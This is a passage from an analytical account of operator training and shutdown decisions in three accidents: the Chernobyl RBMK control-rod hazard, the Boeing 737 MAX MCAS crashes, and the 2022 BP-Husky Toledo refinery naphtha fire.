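### What the designers knew and what reached the operators

An earlier accident had exposed the weakness. In November 1975, an RBMK reactor at Leningrad, running with a margin well below 15, suffered fuel damage and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. According to the Shteynberg commission, the people who ran the other RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

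The margin limits of 26 and 15 rods entered the regulations after that accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, who was in charge of the 1986 test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the limits were there to keep power evenly distributed through the core. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the documents support his account. The procedures left the margin out of their list of important operating parameters, and their chapter on planned shutdowns did not require anyone to monitor it. A safety report for later Chernobyl units let the chief engineer allow a margin below the normal minimum for up to three days, as long as it stayed at 10 rods or more. None of these provisions suggested that the emergency stop depended on the margin.

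Engineers measured the rod effect directly in late 1983, during start-up tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. According to a translated letter on Forgotten Chernobyl, an unofficial website, lowering one manual control rod from the top at Ignalina added up to 0.01β of reactivity, and lowering 24 emergency rods added 0.03β, where β is roughly the reactivity at which power can multiply within a fraction of a second. These small numbers may help to explain the complacent response. INSAG-7 reports a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect would matter could never occur.

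The Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor, took the hazard more seriously. In December 1983 it warned that a scram at reduced power and a low margin could add reactivity, and it expected closer analysis to find other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn.

In February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor told all RBMK plants that it intended to allow at most 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and to require the rest to be at least half a metre into the core. This limit never entered the operating instructions, and nobody explained the hazard to the operators. The limit was also badly chosen, since by the Shteynberg commission's calculation it would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

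So the plants' managers had been told of a planned restriction, but the operators had been given neither a rule nor a reason for one. It is less clear that anyone deliberately concealed the effect from them, and INSAG thought the matter had apparently been forgotten. Either way, the operators were not taught about a failure condition that the designers had measured on this same reactor.

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

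V. P. Volkov led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety. Within a week of the accident, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, and blamed the rods and the steam effect. Experts at the power ministry reached similar conclusions in May. In June a government council chaired by Aleksandrov blamed the accident entirely on staff errors, and the Soviet delegation in Vienna did not mention the rod effect.

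INSAG found the Soviet account plausible and could not check the rules that the operators had supposedly broken. Analysts outside the Soviet Union could not reproduce such a fast power surge from the steam effect alone, so they proposed another mechanism, the positive scram. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987, and several of the charges against the operators later had to change.

| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
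|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer could authorise it and did; it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the trip for loss of both turbines | The trip would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
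| Margin below 15 rods | A violation | A violation, and much more dangerous than INSAG-1 had recognised |

The third row follows from the rod design. An automatic trip would have inserted the same rods from the same positions as the button did, so leaving every protection switched on would not have removed the hazard.

INSAG-7 still placed some blame on the operators. They had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and they had run the reactor with nearly all its rods withdrawn. This would have delayed a shutdown even with well-designed rods, because an absorber has little effect while it is still at the edge of the core. Trained operators could fairly be expected to know about this delay, but general training in reactor physics would not have taught them that inserting the rods could increase power.

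The Shteynberg commission also described how a crew could have reached much the same state while obeying the rules. An automatic power reduction from full power, starting with a margin of 26, could have left the reactor at 200 to 300 megawatts with a margin below 15 about an hour later. Shutting it down from there might have ended the same way.

### Why the button, and how much the rods did

Nobody has established why the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The official Soviet account suggested that he was reacting to rising power, but the Shteynberg commission found no earlier recorded reading that called for a response. The reactor was due to stop for maintenance, so he may have been ending the test. In that case, the shutdown itself started the accident, as the commission believed.

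The reactor's design institute disagreed. In a 1990 study it accepted that the rods had shifted the power towards the bottom of the core, but it calculated that the surge was too small to damage the fuel and argued that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps or steam entering the core. The institute had reason to prefer an explanation other than its own rods, but the calculations on both sides were shaky. Abagyan's group compared three computer models, whose estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power, and none of them reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the shutdown button was pressed. Dyatlov raised a different objection in Nuclear Engineering International, rejecting INSAG's view that the high coolant flow had caused boiling right at the bottom of the core.

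INSAG judged that the rods were probably a decisive factor, but that this might never be known for certain. The dispute matters less for training than for the physics, because all sides accepted that a scram from that state could add reactivity. The operators did not know this.

### What the operators needed to know

The international standard for the process industries, described earlier, requires operators to learn when to use manual shutdown. The operators at Chernobyl also needed to know when it would no longer work safely. The Shteynberg commission thought that by about 12:30 a.m. they may already have been unable to scram the reactor without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. A warning on the shutdown button would have come too late, so operators needed to be taught not to recover power by withdrawing more rods, because the emergency stop depends on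 the rods still in the core.

The operators had ignored the 15-rod limit the previous morning, so they might also have ignored a warning about the shutdown system. But they thought the limit was for keeping power even across the core, which a skilled operator might expect to do by hand. The commission thought they might have acted differently had they known that breaking the limit could compromise their means of stopping the reactor, which is plausible but can't be tested.

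Training was also a weaker remedy than the changes engineers made after the accident. They replaced the rods with a design that left no water column at the bottom, installed a faster shutdown system and put a readout of the margin in the control room. The minimum margin rose from 15 to 30 rods. Better training could have helped operators avoid the danger in the more than two years between the Ignalina tests and the accident, while the old rods were still in use.

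## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019: an automatic function left out of pilot training

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other: Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both aircraft, a false sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Unlike the Chernobyl operators, who knew that their shutdown system existed, the Lion Air pilots had not been told about MCAS.

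Before the second crash, Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had described the failure to airlines and told them which switches would stop it. The Ethiopian crew used those switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

### What MCAS did

Pilots of a 737 raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail. These are attached to the stabiliser, a larger surface whose angle determines how the aircraft flies when nobody is pulling or pushing. Adjusting the stabiliser is called trimming. Pilots normally trim with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor, but they can also trim by hand with a wheel beside their knees. If the stabiliser is far out of position, they have to pull or push hard on the column just to fly level.

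The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls when this angle gets too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS to counter this nose-up push. MCAS trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold, if the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted.

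The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. A needless shutdown in a chemical plant usually leaves the process safe, but an aircraft that has just taken off can't stop, so the needless activation of MCAS was itself dangerous.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switch, but it started again five seconds after they let go if the reading was still high. To keep it from restarting, they had to set two cutout switches, which disconnected the trim motor. That also disabled their own electric trim, so they had to trim with the hand wheel.

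### One false reading, three procedures

A false angle of attack reading disrupted more than MCAS. On all three flights described below, the captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground, which is normally a warning of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings dropped below the first officer's, and the displays showed alerts that the readings disagreed. MCAS activated later, once the flaps were up.

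Pilots had a separate procedure for each sign. The NTSB describes one of these procedures, and *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes the other two.

| What the pilots notice | Procedure | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| Column shakes | Stall recovery | Hold the column firmly, disengage autopilot and automatic throttle, lower the nose |
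| Airspeeds disagree | Airspeed unreliable | Disengage autopilot and automatic throttle, switch off the guidance display, set a fixed pitch and thrust |
| Stabiliser moves by itself | Runaway stabiliser | Hold the column firmly, disengage autopilot and automatic throttle, set the cutout switches, trim by hand |

All three procedures include disengaging the autopilot and the automatic throttle, so a crew could have taken those steps before working out the cause. Only the runaway-stabiliser procedure stopped MCAS, and the condition it was meant for was the hardest to spot. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway from continuous movement, but MCAS ran for up to ten seconds, stopped when a pilot used the thumb switch, paused and began again. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because an older function called speed trim moves the stabiliser during manual flight.

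### The two Lion Air flights

The aircraft later used for flight 610 had the same fault on 28 October 2018, with a different crew. The captain's column shook for the whole flight. The crew countered several MCAS activations with the thumb switch before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches to cutout, put them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and set them to cutout again, which in effect tested his diagnosis. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand until they landed. They also had the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, unlike the two later crews.

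After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a pressure warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention him reporting the shaking column or the stabiliser. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that the crew's defect entry was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault. As at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, one crew survived the failure, but the next crew did not learn what the first had found out.

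The next day's crew faced the same shaking control column and disagreeing instruments. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS acted more than 20 times. The pilots reversed each activation until the last few, which they only partly countered. They never used the cutout switches.

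The Lion Air pilots' response worked for several minutes, but they did not know that they were countering a fault they could switch off. According to the Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the Indonesian investigators concluded that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to this malfunction. They also blamed poor maintenance and the reliance on a single sensor. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the investigators' report.

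### Why the training left MCAS out

Many of Boeing's customers already flew earlier 737s. A pilot who moves to a new version of the same aircraft takes differences training, which covers only what has changed. Boeing wanted this training to be a short computer course with no simulator sessions. Those sessions would have cost airlines money and taken pilots off the schedule.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020, after investigating the aircraft's design and certification, that Boeing had a strong incentive to avoid simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. The committee also cited minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work, and decided to describe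 it outside the company as an addition to speed trim.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, which made it more likely to act in ordinary flight. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training specialists about this extension. As a result, the FAA's training requirements for the MAX did not mention MCAS, nor did the airline manuals and courses based on them. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

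Boeing also had a technical argument. A manual can't usefully describe every function in an airliner, and the cutout switches disconnect the trim motor whatever is driving it. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. On this view, pilots who recognise the effect don't need to know its cause. But that works only if they recognise the effect, among all the others, in time.

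### Four seconds, and how Boeing tested them

Before an aircraft enters service, its maker rates each possible failure by how much harm it could do. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure could increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control, but pilots are expected to cope.

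That rating was based on the assumption that pilots would cope quickly. Boeing told the NTSB that it had expected pilots to recognise the movement readily, counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

The House committee reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee criticised Boeing for not sharing this with the FAA or the airlines, but accepted that no rule had required the company to do so.

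The difference between four and ten seconds matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second. In four seconds it moved about 1.1 degrees, but ten seconds was long enough for a complete activation of roughly 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's other simulator tests were less demanding than a real failure. To check the hazard rating, its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the test pilots had to diagnose only the moving stabiliser, without a shaking column or disagreement messages. Boeing re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after it revised MCAS in 2016 and kept the same rating.

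The rating then determined how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training were. An optimistic assumption about pilots thus made it easier to accept a design that relied on one sensor, and removed the reason for training that might have made the assumption true.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB found that the crews of the three flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most direct was that Boeing should reassess every 737 MAX failure for which it had assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, accounting for all the alerts that could sound at once. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB wanted makers of other large US-certified airliners to do the same, and asked the FAA to alert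 foreign regulators.

Two recommendations were that the FAA develop sound ways to check assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures, and then require manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

In its last two recommendations, the NTSB called for displays that help pilots find the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once. It cited the precedent of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its crew failed to connect a series of failure messages with the right procedure.

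NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the accompanying announcement that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. It made a narrower, well-supported finding that Boeing had tested whether pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but not whether they could do so while the control column was shaking and the instruments disagreed, which airlines needed to know.

### What the Ethiopian crew had learned

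On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim and growing force on the column. It instructed pilots to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. A note added that they could use electric trim to relieve the force before moving the switches to cutout.

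Regulators required airlines to pass on these instructions but not to provide formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines distributed them through Logipad, an electronic document system. The BEA objected that the airline had no other channel and could not tell whether its pilots had read or understood the material.

*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), gives the pilots' records. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and had taken the computer course in July 2018. His three listed sessions in a MAX simulator all came before the Lion Air crash. The first officer had 361 flying hours. He passed a simulator check in December 2018, after the new instructions came out, but nothing in his record indicates that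 he practised an MCAS failure. CAPA reports that the Ethiopian investigators' later recommendations included training simulators that can reproduce an angle-of-attack fault.

The airline had also asked Boeing safety questions. The EAIB listed Boeing's failure to address them as a contributing factor, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

### Ethiopian 302, second by second

The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, while the right one read about 15. The column began to shake, and 77 seconds later, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS acted for the first time. In the table, a lower stabiliser figure means the nose is trimmed further down. Each unit is about one degree, and the aircraft had taken off at 5.6 units.

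| Time since MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS starts | 4.6 |
| 9 s | MCAS stops; the captain is pulling with about 90 pounds of force | 2.1 |
| 14 s | Captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS starts again; the captain reverses it with nine seconds of trim | 2.3 afterwards |
| 35 s | First officer suggests the cutout switches | |
| 38 s | Crew sets the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
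| 1 min 54 s | First officer reports that trimming by hand is not working | 2.3 |
| 3 min 11 s | Crew has switched electric trim back on | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS acts for five seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 min 44 s | Recordings end | |

The instructions had probably helped. A first officer with very little experience named the right switches after 35 seconds, which the Lion Air 610 crew had not done in more than six minutes. But 35 seconds was almost nine times the response time assumed in the guidance, and by then the stabiliser was badly out of position.

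The cutout switches stop the stabiliser wherever it is. The captain had reversed the second MCAS activation but very little of the first. He stopped trimming when the ground-proximity warnings disappeared, although he was still pulling with about 80 pounds of force. His nine seconds of trim had undone about seven seconds of MCAS movement, which implies a rate of roughly 0.2 units a second. At that rate, about eleven more seconds of trimming would have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units before the crew set the switches. MCAS could not have moved it in the meantime, because it stayed off while a pilot was trimming and for five seconds afterwards.

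With the motor disconnected, the crew depended on the hand wheel, which they could not turn. The force needed to turn it rises with airspeed, and the aircraft was already flying at 332 knots when they set the switches and soon passed its limit of 340. The engines were still near take-off thrust, partly because the same false reading had prevented the automatic throttle from reducing it. There was no explicit alert about this, only a small display that read "ARM" when it should have read "N1". The crew did not pull the throttles back themselves, although they could have.

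After two and a half minutes of pulling, the pilots switched electric trim back on, contrary to the new instructions. They could then use it to raise the nose, but did so only twice, briefly. MCAS started again five seconds later.

The instructions identified the failure and the switches, and mentioned trimming first, but the pilots had not physically practiced the sequence. A simulator session could have shown them that the column stays heavy after the warnings stop, and how long they have to hold the thumb switch to relieve it. They could also have learned that the hand wheel may be impossible to turn at high speed, much as the operator in the tank example has to find out how long it takes to reach the hand valve. Surprise probably also slowed the crew, as it does pilots in simulator experiments.

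Practice might not have saved this flight. The Lion Air crew of 28 October survived without practice or instructions, but they had more time and a hand wheel that they could turn. Training for this failure should not assume that a crew will have either advantage.

### The dispute over the crew's part

The EAIB named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading as the only probable cause. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the EAIB called the activation "unrecoverable", while the NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the event included among the causes. The BEA agreed with the EAIB about MCAS's role but wrote that the crew's inadequate actions had also contributed, especially before MCAS first activated.

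The BEA bases its case mainly on those 77 seconds. The crew should have followed the stall procedure when the column shook and the unreliable-airspeed procedure when the airspeeds disagreed, but they completed neither. Both procedures included disengaging the automatic throttle, which might have kept the speed low enough for the crew to turn the hand wheel later. Instead, the captain tried to engage the autopilot and succeeded on the third attempt. The BEA thought the pilots had probably never noticed the disagreement messages, and that the first officer was overwhelmed from the start.

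The captain may have had reasons for wanting the autopilot. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* cites training manual guidance that using automation as much as possible reduces workload in an abnormal situation. It also notes that the bulletin issued after the Lion Air crash described the sensor failure as a problem of manual flight. MCAS acted only with the autopilot off, so a pilot who remembered that wording could have thought the autopilot would protect against it. Nobody knows whether the captain reasoned this way.

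The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. AirInsight quotes the EAIB's view that the sensor had a production defect, and the EAIB listed earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the aircraft. The BEA replied that the sensor manufacturer's tests ruled out every cause except an object, most likely a bird, hitting the vane. The BEA has the stronger evidence, but the cause matters little for training because the pilots would have faced the same readings either way.

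"Unrecoverable" is too strong a description of MCAS in general, because one crew recovered from it. It may be accurate for Ethiopian 302 by the final activation, but not for the first half-minute, when the captain's trim switch was working. The crew's mistakes mattered, but they do not justify Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond, since three crews at two airlines met this failure and none responded as Boeing had expected. A report that omits the crew's actions from the causes also misses what the airline should have taught them. The BEA complained that the Ethiopian report failed to analyse the crew's behaviour in relation to their training and experience. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, also wanted investigators to explore why the pilots had not acted effectively.

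### What had to change before the MAX flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and it stayed grounded for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, with conditions for both the aircraft and its pilots.

Boeing's main design change was to make MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and its movement of the stabiliser is limited so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone. Boeing also corrected the display software so that every MAX shows its pilots a warning when the two sensors disagree.

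The FAA required every MAX pilot to train in a full flight simulator before flying the aircraft again. Boeing had worked to avoid such training before recommending it in January 2020. Pilots had to see MCAS act correctly near a stall, trim by hand to counter a runaway stabiliser, and handle a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off.

The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new comparison would have kept MCAS off on all three flights without any action by the pilots. It would not have stopped the control column from shaking or corrected the captain's airspeed reading. Pilots still have to manage both problems, so simulator training includes the false reading at take-off.

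## The Toledo refinery fire, 2022: many alarms and no clear point at which to shut down

Staff at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had most of a day to recognise a failure, compared with minutes for the 737 MAX crews. On 20 September 2022 a distillation tower there ran unsteadily from mid-morning. Managers discussed stopping it but kept it running. That evening flammable liquid filled a drum meant for gas. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released some of it onto the ground to empty the drum. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and both men died of their burns.

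The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, reconstructed the day of the fire in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). It found that the refinery relied on people to respond to alarms where equipment should have acted, and had not told them when to shut down.

### How liquid got into the fuel gas

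The tower, part of a unit called Crude 1, separated heated crude oil by boiling point. The lightest liquid product, naphtha, left the top as vapour, condensed and collected in an overhead drum. From there it normally went to a hydrotreater, which removed impurities, and to a gas plant, which used naphtha to wash sulphur compounds out of gas. The cleaned gas flowed to a fuel gas drum that supplied furnaces and boilers across the refinery. Any liquid in that drum was usually a non-flammable mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas.

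During maintenance in 2022, engineers replaced the sensor that measured water at the bottom of the overhead drum. Water now spilled into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69% instead of 100%, but nobody had told the operators. The trouble began on the evening of 19 September, the day before the fire, when a board operator, who works in the control room, partly closed the drum's water outlet. The reading rose to 69% and stayed there while water flowed out with the naphtha.

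The water disturbed the gas plant, which sent extra liquid towards the hydrotreater and raised the pressure there. Soon after 7 a.m. a relief valve began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. A small drain pipe started leaking at 7:54 and broke off at 8:12, releasing about 63,600 pounds of naphtha. Outside operators, who work among the equipment, sprayed the naphtha with water, and it did not ignite.

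Staff shut down the hydrotreater, closed the naphtha valve to the gas plant and sent gas around the plant through a bypass line (an alternative pipe, not a disabled safety function). They also left the gas inlet to the plant's absorber tower open. The open inlet and the bypass line created a route from the tower to the fuel gas drum. This route was harmless as long as the tower received only gas.

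Crude 1 kept running, although its naphtha could now go only to storage. The tower's pressure stayed above its high alarm point for about eight hours. Shortly before 5 p.m. the new night shift tried to reduce the naphtha by cutting all the light crude oil, about a third of the feed. The control system replaced it with heavy crude. This abrupt change upset the tower's temperatures, and its cooling loops failed one after another. A surge of vapour condensed in the overhead drum, and the drum's level rose from 47% to 89% within five minutes.

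At 5:41 a board operator opened the naphtha valve to the idle gas plant to store the excess there. The operators wanted to keep liquid out of a compressor, because liquid would have tripped it and shut down another unit. They did not know that the day shift had closed the absorber tower's bottom outlet. The tower filled, and at about 6:09 naphtha began spilling through the gas pipes into the fuel gas drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the tower would probably have overflowed even with the outlet open, only more slowly.

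A board operator asked outside operators to check the fuel gas drum and then drain it as fast as they could. Naphtha was flowing towards the drum at more than 18,700 barrels a day, or about 545 gallons a minute, but the enclosed drain to the flare system could carry only about 285 gallons a minute. The outside operators also opened a drain to the sewer. The brothers, one of them a trainee, then opened small valves to the ground and finally removed the cover from a two-inch maintenance valve. Nobody in the control room knew about the release to the ground. A board operator closed the naphtha valve at 7:04, eighteen minutes after the fire started.

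### 3,712 alarms

Engineers call it an alarm flood when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which is about the most a person can analyse and act on. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console for this part of the refinery recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. One board operator normally watched the console, but two were watching it that night, one of whom had worked alone in the control room for less than a month.

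From 6:10 to 6:17 the console received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. The operators had to work out the cause of each alarm and whether it mattered more than the one before. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 and was coloured to show high priority, but the radio call to check the drum came more than five minutes later.

The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the route the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in a minute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. A board operator had also shelved the absorber tower's two high-level alarms, temporarily taking them off the active list. That was understandable while operators were deliberately filling the tower, but it removed the warning that the tower was full.

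The refinery made little use of two standard ways to suppress repeated alarms. One is a short delay before an alarm sounds or clears. The other is a deadband, a margin that the reading must cross before the alarm can clear and sound again. The Board concluded that these would have made the flood of alarms more manageable and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The second conclusion is less certain, because the console received alarms from 203 sources in those 75 minutes, 765 alarms in all. Even if each source had sounded only once, the operators would have received about 27 alarms every ten minutes. Under guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset is "hard to cope with". Suppressing whole groups of irrelevant alarms might have helped more.

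Monthly statistics had given little warning. An industry standard, ISA 18.2, recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about 7.2 hours a month, which could all fall on one operator's shift. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes the standard, to add targets for single floods. The Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* contains a similar request for the refinery to analyse individual floods and shorten them.

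An alarm flood can itself be a trigger condition for shutting down the unit, even if no single reading would justify it, because operators who cannot keep up with their alarms may miss the one that matters.

### What the operators had learned about the drum

The fuel gas drum had two level sensors, and the difference between their readings could have warned operators that the drum probably held a flammable liquid. One sensor used radar and gave the correct height for any liquid. The other inferred height from the liquid's weight, and technicians had calibrated it for amine and water. Naphtha weighs about 28% less than water, so when the radar reading reached 100%, the weight-based reading stopped at about 67%.

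The refinery had no procedure or instructions for a high level in this drum. Several staff assumed it held amine and water. The shift supervisor suggested having breathing apparatus nearby because of toxic hydrogen sulphide, but apparently did not expect a flammable liquid. Opening a valve on the weight-based sensor then made its reading fall to zero, as though the drum were emptying.

Draining was also routine. Board operators reported a high level by radio, outside operators drained the vessel, and the level went down. A general procedure prohibited draining material to the ground, but operators had no instruction to find and stop the source of the liquid before draining this drum. Someone who had learned only this response would keep opening drains when the level did not fall.

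The same overflow had happened in November 2019. After a loss of steam, operators opened the same naphtha valve to relieve the overhead drum, and naphtha reached the fuel gas drum through the bypass line. They cut the flow before any naphtha reached the furnaces. The sensors disagreed in the same way, and the first incident report recorded the disagreement. But the investigation focused on a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant and produced no long-term action to prevent another overflow.

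The next hazard review of the gas plant, in February 2020, left out the incident because the fuel gas drum belonged to the Crude 1 review. BP had completed the Crude 1 review in March 2019, before the incident, and the next was not due for five years. BP also had not effectively told operators about the incident, so the warning, like the one from Davis-Besse, did not reach the people who needed it.

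### When the unit could have stopped

The fire followed a series of decisions, several of them made hours before anyone opened a drain.

| Time | What staff did | What might have prevented the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 7:48 to 7:55 a.m. | The refinery coordinator delayed approval to bypass the shaking relief valve and its heat exchanger | Earlier approval, which might have avoided the pipe break |
| Late morning | Kept Crude 1 running after its pressure had twice exceeded 38 psi | Shutting it down or putting it on circulation |
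| 3 to 4 p.m. | Managers and engineers rejected both options | Choosing either one |
| 4:56 p.m. | The night shift cut all the light crude | A smaller or slower change |
| 5:41 p.m. | A board operator opened the valve to the gas plant | Keeping it closed, though the overhead drum was nearly full |
| After 6:10 p.m. | Drained the fuel gas drum with the valve still open | Closing the valve |

Circulation means stopping the feed while oil keeps moving through the tower and the furnace burns at a lower temperature. It would have stabilised Crude 1 without a full shutdown. Someone wrote an email summarising the afternoon meeting but never sent it. The instruction in the meeting notes was to lower the furnace temperature, but a night-shift board operator was told to restore the cooling loops. The night coordinator told investigators that he had never seen the refinery run in this state and had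 no technical guidance for it.

BP's policy on abnormal situations covered only a short list of cases, such as the loss of an instrument that affected a safety system. It relied mainly on a risk assessment form, which staff could complete to get permission to continue in a mode that nobody had planned for. The policy did not set a limit at which they should stop.

After the accident, the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, wrote a procedure for losing the cooling loops that calls for shutdown or circulation if the tower's pressure stays too high. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it would have stopped Crude 1 before noon. That is unsurprising, because the people who wrote it knew which readings it had to respond to. But engineers could have based a shutdown limit years earlier on the settings of the tower's relief valves, which were set to open between 38 and 40 psi. The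 Board recommended that the refinery define when an abnormal situation is becoming too difficult to manage and what staff should then do.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already required written conditions for emergency shutdown under its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, and BP considered every unit in the refinery to be covered. Under paragraph (f), operating procedures must state when emergency shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. They must also give operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them and the steps to correct or avoid this. Paragraph (g) requires employers to train operators in these procedures, with emphasis on emergency operations including shutdown, and to provide refresher training at least every three years. The IEC 61511 training list includes when to use manual shutdown, but the US rule also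 requires employers to write the conditions down.

At Toledo, the Board found no guidance on which abnormal conditions should lead staff to shut down Crude 1 or put it on circulation. That appears to fall short of the purpose of paragraph (f), though the Board does not rule on compliance. OSHA issued citations in March 2023 and proposed a penalty of $156,250. An employer could try to satisfy the wording of paragraph (f) by listing sudden events, such as a fire or power failure, and leaving out a tower that is unstable for eight hours. The Board warned companies that managing abnormal situations takes more than complying with the rule.

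### Knowing when to stop and feeling entitled to

Some of the refinery's procedures gave every qualified operator full authority to shut down a unit in unsafe conditions. The industry calls this stop-work authority. Some operators told the Board that they felt able to use it, and some had done so before.

In the morning, outside operators recognised the danger, and one warned over the radio that the shaking relief valve was "going to tear something up" and asked for approval to shut it off. Asking was reasonable, because isolating a relief valve removes protection against high pressure. But operators could have shut down the hydrotreater without approval, and the emergency shutdown began only after the pipe broke.

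In the evening the operators did not recognise how serious the situation was. One board operator described it as a "normal upset" and remembered thinking "we can get this". Encouraging him more to use his authority would probably not have helped, because he did not think the situation called for it. The coordinator ordered a refinery-wide shutdown at 6:27, once he knew that liquid had reached the furnaces. By then naphtha had filled the drum and the draining had begun.

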